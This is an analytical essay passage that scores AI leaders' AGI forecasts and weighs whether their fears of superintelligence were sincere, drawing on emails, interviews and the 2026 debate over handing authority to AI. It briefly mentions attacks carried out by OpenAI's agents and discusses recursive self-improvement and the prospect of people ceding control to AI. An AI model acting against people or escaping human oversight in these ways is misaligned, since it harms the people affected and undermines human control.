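| Neuroscientists understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards | Partly right. They know much more, but still disagree about what the brain's dopamine signals mean |
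| Many groups work on AGI modelled on the brain | Wrong about the design. Many groups work on AGI, but mostly with language models |
| There is no practical theory of Friendly AI | Right, and still true in December 2026 |

Legg's written forecast from the same year was too optimistic about hardware. According to *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, he expected exaflop computers to be "commonplace by 2020", but the first one appeared on the official list of the fastest supercomputers in 2022. He also concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore", but the cost of computing became the laboratories' biggest problem and the main reason OpenAI took money from investors.

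Legg did better on software. He guessed that within ten years researchers would have generative models good enough to serve as an AGI's cortex, the 
brain's outer layer. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was much too weak for that role, but its successors became the basis of today's most capable systems. The techniques Legg listed did not include the transformer, which did not yet exist.

His most important prediction was that people would be able to build very capable machines before they knew how to make them safe. He has since become more hopeful. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve the problem by 2028. He argued that later work had dealt with some of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values. Two years are left, and METR's doubts about the evidence for the safety of Anthropic's models suggest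 that much work remains.

### Sutskever's memo of July 2017

On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman under the subject "The business of building AGI". His message contains the most specific forecasts in the OpenAI emails. He was arguing for spending much more on computers, which gave him a reason to choose early dates.

| Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong, and still not true |
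| AI solves "a long-standing unproven theorem" | July 2020 | About six years late |
| AI wins programming competitions "consistently" | July 2020 | About five years late |
| "Convincing chatbots", though none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right |
| AI hardware becomes ten times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | Wrong by a factor of thousands |
| An overnight experiment has "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm | July 2021 at the earliest | Nobody can test it, because nobody had the algorithm |
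| Researchers find that algorithm | Two to four years later | Wrong, if the test is AGI by July 2025 |

**Robotics.** OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019 but succeeded on only one in five of the hardest scrambles. The company closed its robotics team before the end of 2021. No robot can yet do the range of physical jobs that an ordinary person can.

**The theorem.** Read literally, this prediction had already come true when Sutskever made it. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by searching through logical steps. Sutskever presumably meant a system that had learned mathematics. As late as January 2026, Amodei wrote only that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems. By September AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which Alberto cited as a sign that developers did not fully control the pace.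 In October OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and in November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Sutskever's date was six years too early, but the results were far more impressive than the one he had predicted.

**Programming competitions.** In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the average competitor in programming contests. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best human team solved 11.

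In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot whose replies people judged sensible and specific 79% of the time, compared with 86% for human replies. That made Meena reasonably convincing, though most people had no access to a good chatbot until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The mistake about hardware helps explain the others. The predicted tenfold improvement each year would have made AI hardware 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in four or five years. Nvidia's leading chip for training AI became only about eight times faster between 2017 and 2022. Developers made up part of the difference by buying many more chips, but that took years and cost billions of dollars.

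Sutskever also expected researchers to find the algorithm by having agents compete in simulated worlds. The breakthrough came instead from training models on text. But he was right, well before most researchers agreed, that computing power would decide how far AI could go.

Altman made a much shorter-term forecast in December 2018, when he told Musk he hoped OpenAI would be able to generate short stories and have "a good dialogue bot" the following year. GPT-2 was writing short stories by February 2019, but the dialogue bot took almost four years.

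### Musk's odds

Musk gave probabilities, which are harder to score than dates. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% in two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. DeepMind had not built AGI by 2019, but that doesn't prove him wrong, because things with a 10% chance usually don't happen. It is also unclear whether he meant the chance of success by that date or eventually.

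In December 2018 Elon Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1.

| Forecast | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens |
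|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

Musk's forecast about OpenAI would have received the worst possible score if it had been unconditional. But it assumed that OpenAI wouldn't change, and he could fairly say that it did, since within a year it set up a for-profit company and took investment from Microsoft. He had also said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Microsoft had invested about $3 billion by the time ChatGPT came out, spread over more than three years, so OpenAI succeeded with much less than he thought it needed.

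### The dates the leaders give now

Most of the leaders' recent forecasts are for dates between 2027 and the early 2030s. TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* collected several of them in March 2025.

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | Early 2030s |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | No deadline |
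| Musk | February 2025 | AI smarter than all humans combined | "Around 2029 or 2030" |
| Altman and Musk | March 2025 | Their systems do most mental work at least as well as people | Early 2029 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further | No deadline |
| Hassabis | 2026 | About an even chance of AGI by the end of the decade | 2030 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws last "only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

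In October 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI might be little more than a year away. In June 2026 he still thought it might be that close, but he had become more confident. His forecast in *Policy on the AI Exponential* will be wrong if the scaling laws hold until mid-2028 and there is still no "country of geniuses in a datacenter", whereas a forecast that something "could" happen by a certain date can't be proved wrong.

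### How the leaders' language changed

In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and warned that progress might suddenly go vertical. His June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" described the takeoff as one smooth curve that only looks vertical to people looking ahead. He wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that this was so far much less strange than he would have expected. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could have original insights, and AI's mathematical discoveries have confirmed this. He thought 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world.

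By 2026 he had returned to some of the caution of his 2015 posts, though he still expected most people to benefit. After AI company staff published an open letter about slowing down automated AI research, he told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to *Should we pace AI self-improvement*.

Amodei's proposals became stricter three times in less than a year. In "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026, he wrote that AI would give humanity "almost unimaginable power". But he rejected the argument that powerful AI would inevitably, or even probably, turn against people. He thought it wrongly assumed a machine would pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text. He worried more that training would go wrong unpredictably. He wanted only limited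 rules at first, with stricter ones if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

By June Amodei wanted governments to treat the most capable models like aircraft, with compulsory tests and the power to block a release. He said AI might later need rules more like those for nuclear materials. In September he asked companies to slow down, and in November he published five principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised one of them as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In October, however, Anthropic had told investors that its business depended on automating AI research. The two positions are compatible only if the law would allow a good deal of automation before the limit applied.

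Amodei attributed his change of mind in September to faster progress and the attacks by OpenAI's agents. He had said in January that new evidence might change his mind. His view of the danger has changed less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

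Hassabis's language has changed least. He stumbled over the word "AGI" in 2010, but by 2026 he was saying in ordinary interviews that it could arrive by 2028. He still talks more often about what AGI could do for science than about superintelligence.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders argued in public about how much power people should give to superintelligent AI. Early in the month Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and neither he nor Altman named Anthropic.

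Three days later Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei thought people would, and should, safely hand over authority to AI instead of fighting to keep it (Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*). Axios also described an old slide from an Anthropic product presentation that called the company's vision of a better world a "utopia ruled by god in a box" (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026)).

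Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubted this, but argued that people should keep the right to govern themselves even if it were true. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

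He did want AI to do more tasks by itself, such as driving cars and designing drugs. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently.

His earlier remarks were less clear. In late 2024 he predicted that AI would act as leader and give orders to people and other machines. In February 2026 he said that people would want to hand over to AI where lives or safety were at stake. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that his reply did not address these remarks. The first is a prediction and the second is about particular tasks, so neither contradicts his opposition to government by AI.

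The evidence about Anthropic's staff is fairly weak. Most of it comes from unnamed sources and a years-old slide that may have been a joke. Anthropic's competitors also benefit from the story. But Amodei's distinction between tasks and government may become hard to keep up. If AI systems ran most hospitals, companies and armies one task at a time, elected politicians could keep their legal powers and still have few real decisions left to make.

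### Which of the founding claims the leaders still hold

Nobody in the November dispute questioned whether superintelligence was possible. The leaders still hold most of the four claims behind the laboratories, but their views have diverged most on who should build AGI first.

| Leader | AGI within their lifetime | Superintelligence soon afterwards | Extreme outcome | It matters who builds AGI first |
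|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | Yes, through a gradual takeoff that has begun | Yes, and he stresses the benefits | Less than in 2015, as he expects many good AGI companies |
| Amodei | Yes, perhaps by 2028 | Yes, and he thinks self-improvement is starting | Yes, though people's choices will decide which | Yes, and he wants democracies to stay ahead |
| Hassabis | Yes, by about 2030 | He says less about this | Yes, and he won't put a number on the danger | He wanted one careful project, and now supports coordination |
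| Legg | Yes, with an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028 | Probably, but full AGI alone may take several more years | Yes, and he thinks people can get it right | He has said little about this in public |
| Musk | Yes, within a few years | Yes, by about 2030 | Yes, with a 20% chance of "annihilation" | He runs a competing laboratory |

Legg's timetable departs most clearly from a fast takeoff. It puts three to six years between AI that matches a typical person and AI that matches the most gifted people, so superintelligence would come even later. His 2009 scenario, by contrast, allowed for a sudden jump as soon as someone used a bigger computer.

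Altman founded OpenAI because he thought someone other than Google should build AGI first. In September 2026 his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that the leaders also disagree about whether it is safer to spread powerful AI widely or to restrict it. People who want to restrict it have to care a great deal about which company builds it first, because that company would decide who else could use it. Those who want to spread it have less reason to care, provided the winner shares.

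## Whether the belief was sincere and how much it explains

The laboratories' founders became powerful, and most of them rich, by building a technology that they said might end the world. Many critics have doubted that they meant it. Even if they were sincere, the belief may have mattered less than they thought, because companies that didn't share it were also building increasingly capable AI.

### Four explanations

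The simplest explanation is that the founders believed what they said. The journalist Garrison Lovely defended this view in December 2024, in reply to people who thought Big Tech had invented the warnings.

Some critics think the warnings are publicity, because a company that says its product could destroy humanity also implies that the product is extremely powerful. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued that long-term risks suit AI companies because they don't threaten profits. If AI stays under control, business continues, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, the group argued, companies can avoid answering for harms such as discrimination. But AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously itself, and it doesn't accuse the founders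 of pretending.

The journalist Karen Hao emphasises ambition. She interviewed more than 260 people for *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. She told Big Think that Musk and Altman were unhappy that Google dominated AI and wanted to dominate it themselves, so they came up with "a really good story" about why this was morally right.

Hao also compares the belief to a religion in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace it to seven ideologies they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings radically, and Torres regards the other six as largely built on that hope. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says in *The TESCREAL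 Bundle*, a page about the pair's 2024 paper, that the values behind much of the push for AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

| Explanation | What the founders should have done if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere conviction | Said the same things in private, and before they had anything to sell, and made sacrifices for them |
| Publicity | Talked about danger mainly when it helped them sell products, raise money or influence regulators |
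| Ambition or control | Resisted arrangements that made AGI safer but reduced their own power |
| Quasi-religious movement | Picked up the belief from a close group and kept it whatever the evidence |

### What the founders said before they had products

Legg was warning about superintelligence before DeepMind existed, when the subject was more likely to harm his career than help it. Altman published his posts in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched. That June he joked in public that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was already planning a laboratory but had no product to advertise.

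OpenAI's founders talked the same way in private. *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) includes notes of a September 2017 call with Musk, in which Sutskever suggested that the mission was "to minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". He may have been saying what Musk wanted to hear, but in 2023 he also told his own staff, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", according to an extract from Hao's book quoted by Fortune (2025).

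People can also believe something without acting on it. In their 2017 "Honest Thoughts" email, Sutskever and Brockman compared their neglect of who would control AGI to that of AI experts who ignore safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". They seem to have realised that they too had been acting as if they didn't quite believe they would build it.

### Did researchers give up money to join?

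On 21 February 2016 Brockman emailed Musk a list of what OpenAI was paying and what its researchers could earn elsewhere. Members of the founding team received $275,000 a year, and new recruits received $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000.

| Researcher | Yearly pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's yearly cash offer |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (a verbal offer from Facebook) | $275,000 |
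| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook | $300,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google | $275,000 |
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 | $275,000 |

The founding team also received 0.25% of YC's stock, as Goodfellow would if he joined. This was worth about $260,000 by Brockman's valuation method. Zaremba still gave up a great deal of money, but Schulman gave up little or none. Tulloch worried about the size of the pay cut and stayed at Facebook.

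OpenAI relied on pay as well as conviction to keep its researchers. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make them large counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay. The founding team got another $100,000 each, and OpenAI asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. Its most sought-after researchers got much more than the standard package. According to its 2016 tax filing, OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year and Goodfellow more than $800,000.

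The pay cuts show that some researchers had motives other than money, but these need not have included a good outcome for humanity. OpenAI also offered talented colleagues and the freedom to publish. Brockman noted that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, but he didn't think "anyone good" was accepting. Leading researchers apparently turned down high pay for many reasons, whether or not they expected superintelligence.

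### How OpenAI used its mission to recruit and raise money

Three days before the launch, Musk complained about the opening of OpenAI's announcement. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote to Altman, adding that he wasn't sure Brockman understood this. He had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't provide. The nonprofit eventually received about $130 million in donations.

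The mission helped OpenAI compete with richer companies for researchers. On launch day Altman told Musk that the researchers were saying DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. Hao told Democracy Now! that Altman had chosen a nonprofit partly to attract researchers, because he was starting late and couldn't outspend Google.

Musk and Brockman both talked about moral standing as an asset. In the September 2017 call, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the "moral high ground" when OpenAI changed its structure. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, he wanted OpenAI to try to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, give governments unbiased advice and "be perceived as" a benefit to other researchers. Only the last is mainly about appearances, while the first three would require OpenAI to give something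 up. People who sincerely feared AGI would probably want to do those three anyway.

In the same email, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He said these people had an "appetite" for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI could therefore use the belief to raise money, but it could raise more from investors than from donors. This gave it a reason to become a business even if its leaders cared only about the mission.

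### Whether the warnings were mainly publicity

Lovely's main argument was that if warnings about extinction helped to sell AI, the heads of the largest technology firms should have been making them. In late 2024 nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and among their leaders only Musk had said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, said AI was no different from how microwaves work.

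The comparison is good evidence against a conspiracy by the whole industry, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia and Microsoft already had customers and mainly wanted to avoid regulation. A small laboratory also needed recruits, donors and attention, so alarming predictions might have helped a start-up but hurt an established company.

Altman's record doesn't fit the publicity explanation well. His warnings were starkest in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was already a huge success, he said he didn't think people were "all going to go extinct". A sceptic could reply that he used fear to get OpenAI started and dropped it once cheerful predictions worked better. He may also have become less worried as he watched the technology develop. His public statements don't show which is true.

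Another version of the charge is that the companies wanted strict rules to keep out smaller competitors. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, contrary to what this theory predicts. But OpenAI's opposition makes its earlier warnings look less sincere, since Altman had asked for regulation in 2015. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic decided after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

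OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 also looked like a publicity stunt to many outsiders. In February 2019 it announced the model but withheld the full version, saying people might misuse it. Hao told Big Think that staff who feared AI might kill everyone had led that decision and wanted to buy time for safety work. After someone else released an open copy and nothing terrible happened, people on both sides of the argument inside OpenAI changed their minds somewhat. Her account suggests the fear was real but GPT-2 didn't justify it.

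### Whether the founders wanted power or money

Brockman's private journal is the most embarrassing evidence of personal ambition. In one entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer read him the line and asked why he hadn't given most of his stake in the company to OpenAI's charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Bloomberg Law dated the entry to 2017, and Sherwood News to 21 August 2018. The earlier year is more likely, because Brockman was also considering at the time whether to let Musk take charge, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

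The journal records Brockman's moral doubts as well as his wish to become very rich. In November 2017 he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, and that turning it into a company without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also worried that promising to remain a nonprofit would be a lie if OpenAI became a business three months later. OpenAI chose which surrounding passages to publish, but both sides accept that he wrote these words.

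Money explains Altman's conduct less well. In October 2022 he told Musk that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. That doesn't rule out a desire for power or fame, and in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman complained that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

Brockman also had doubts about Musk. Shivon Zilis, who handled Musk's dealings with OpenAI, had said Musk would not risk his personal fortune on the company because he wouldn't give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?" The question was fair, but Musk also saw Mars as a refuge if something went wrong on Earth. He had also paid for much more of OpenAI than anyone else. He told Brockman that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash, and that some donors named on OpenAI's website had given nothing.

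Musk's demand for control in 2017 fits the ambition explanation best. Sutskever and Brockman's refusal fits it less well, because they risked losing OpenAI's main source of money. But they also had something to gain by refusing, since Musk would otherwise have become their boss.

### Whether the belief works like a religion

Two years before OpenAI began, Altman repeated on his blog a saying that the most successful people create religions, and added that forming a company seemed to be the easiest way to do so. Hao opens her book with this passage, although Altman was writing about ambitious founders in general and didn't mention AI.

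Hao's better evidence comes from OpenAI's staff. Some had changed their beliefs dramatically since joining, which she attributed to their spending every day with intelligent colleagues who all expected AGI. Some people's voices trembled as they told her that AI might kill their families within a few years. Recruitment probably had a similar effect at DeepMind, where Legg used to bring up AGI with job applicants. People in such groups can easily become more confident than the evidence justifies.

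Hao also said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could build AGI, and that believers could not explain how it would feed the hungry. Both objections are weaker now. AI systems can do many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous problems in mathematics. In his 2024 essay, Amodei gave enough detail about biology for readers to check his reasoning, though he was less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease.

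The social ties that Gebru and Torres describe are real. Ben Goertzel, whose work on AGI they regard as central, once employed Legg. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru pointed out that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Altman has also written like a transhumanist. In December 2017 he predicted genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces, and wrote that people would be the first species to design their own descendants.

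The connection with eugenics explains less of why the founders acted. Torres notes that eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, but people can adopt an idea without sharing its inventors' reasons. The OpenAI founders' published emails are about Google, pay, chips and control, and don't mention improving the human species. Larry Page's view of digital minds is closer to that idea, but Musk says he started OpenAI partly because Page's view alarmed him.

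The same ideology has also led people to opposite conclusions. Torres divides its followers into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and "doomers", who think it probably will. Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, wants AGI banned worldwide. The ideology can therefore explain why these people thought AGI was so important, but not why some of them decided to build it.

### Why sincere belief and self-interest can coexist

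Hao at first thought that talk of utopia and extinction was only rhetoric to help the companies gain power. After meeting people who plainly believed it, she concluded that even the "mythmakers" had become believers. She still thinks the belief serves the companies' interests, but it can do that and be sincere, just as a doctor can sincerely recommend an operation and earn money by performing it.

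Someone who expects AGI to decide humanity's future, and who trusts their own judgement, has a moral reason to want control of it. They may also enjoy power. Both motives lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision which was stronger, and the person may not know either. People also tend to check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion, and an ambitious person would like to conclude that they should run the most important project in history.

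Some people who feared AGI decided not to build it and went into research, charity or campaigning instead. The founders were those whose fears and ambitions both gave them reason to build it, which also makes their motives hard to separate.

The most useful evidence comes from occasions when the founders' motives conflicted. Anthropic chose not to release its first version of Claude in 2022 and let OpenAI become the famous company, which is hard to explain by greed. OpenAI gave up its profit caps in 2025, when keeping them would have put off investors. The founders seem to have made real sacrifices for their beliefs, but more readily when their laboratory could still keep competing.

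### Would AI have developed differently without the belief?

The transformer, the most important technical advance of the decade, did not require a laboratory that expected superintelligence. Google Brain, which began in 2011, was not set up to build AGI, and it improved products such as speech recognition and translation. In 2017 eight researchers there and elsewhere in Google invented the transformer to improve machine translation. They trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight chips.

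In a January 2018 email that OpenAI has published, Brockman listed the field's main achievements of the previous five years. He named two "major demonstrations of working systems", one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, and eight other breakthroughs. Two of the eight came from DeepMind, and the other six came from Google, Facebook, Nvidia and graduate students. Most of his list came from outside the AGI laboratories, although he had reason to favour them. He left out the transformer, which had been introduced seven months earlier.

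Computing power explains some of these results. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He thought Google Brain's work was so impressive because it had so many chips, though he was asking for more chips at the time. Cheaper and faster chips would have improved AI even if nobody had believed in AGI.

Without the belief, it is harder to explain why OpenAI, rather than Google, which had far more chips, first turned the transformer into GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Google didn't release its 2020 chatbot, Meena. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. OpenAI's leaders expected larger models to lead towards AGI, so they had a stronger reason to keep spending. But Google also had a profitable search business and a reputation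 to protect, so caution may explain its delay just as well as disbelief.

Most of OpenAI's money came from Microsoft, which didn't share the founders' expectations. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Nadella that he was "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training AI models. Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI the next month. The founders' belief had led them to create a laboratory worth investing in, but Microsoft funded much of its growth because it was competing with Google. O'Brien (2026) noted in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that Musk and Altman agreed at least that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. Once they accepted that, they depended on investors who wanted a profit.

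Facebook, now Meta, at first dismissed the fears and later joined the race. Yann LeCun, who founded its AI laboratory in 2013, hoped machines would eventually reach human-level intelligence, but he called the idea that they would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of AI seemed "farfetched" and that disease and violence were much more likely to cause disasters. The laboratory still did leading research and produced PyTorch, the software most AI researchers came to use.

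In June 2025 Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a month later he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". Altman complained that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Zuckerberg may have changed his mind about the technology, but he also had strong commercial reasons to pursue it. ChatGPT had shown how much people wanted AI assistants, and Meta's latest models had disappointed users. By then a company could pursue superintelligence simply because its rivals were doing so. In 2010, when Thiel paid for half of DeepMind, there was no such market, and a laboratory devoted to AGI needed people who already thought AGI was possible.

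The belief had a clearer effect on the laboratories' rules than on their inventions. Google Brain and Facebook's laboratory never had a profit cap or an independent trust to guard against the misuse of AGI. Meta's first safety framework for advanced models, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Unlike the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it set no threshold for AI that could take over AI research.
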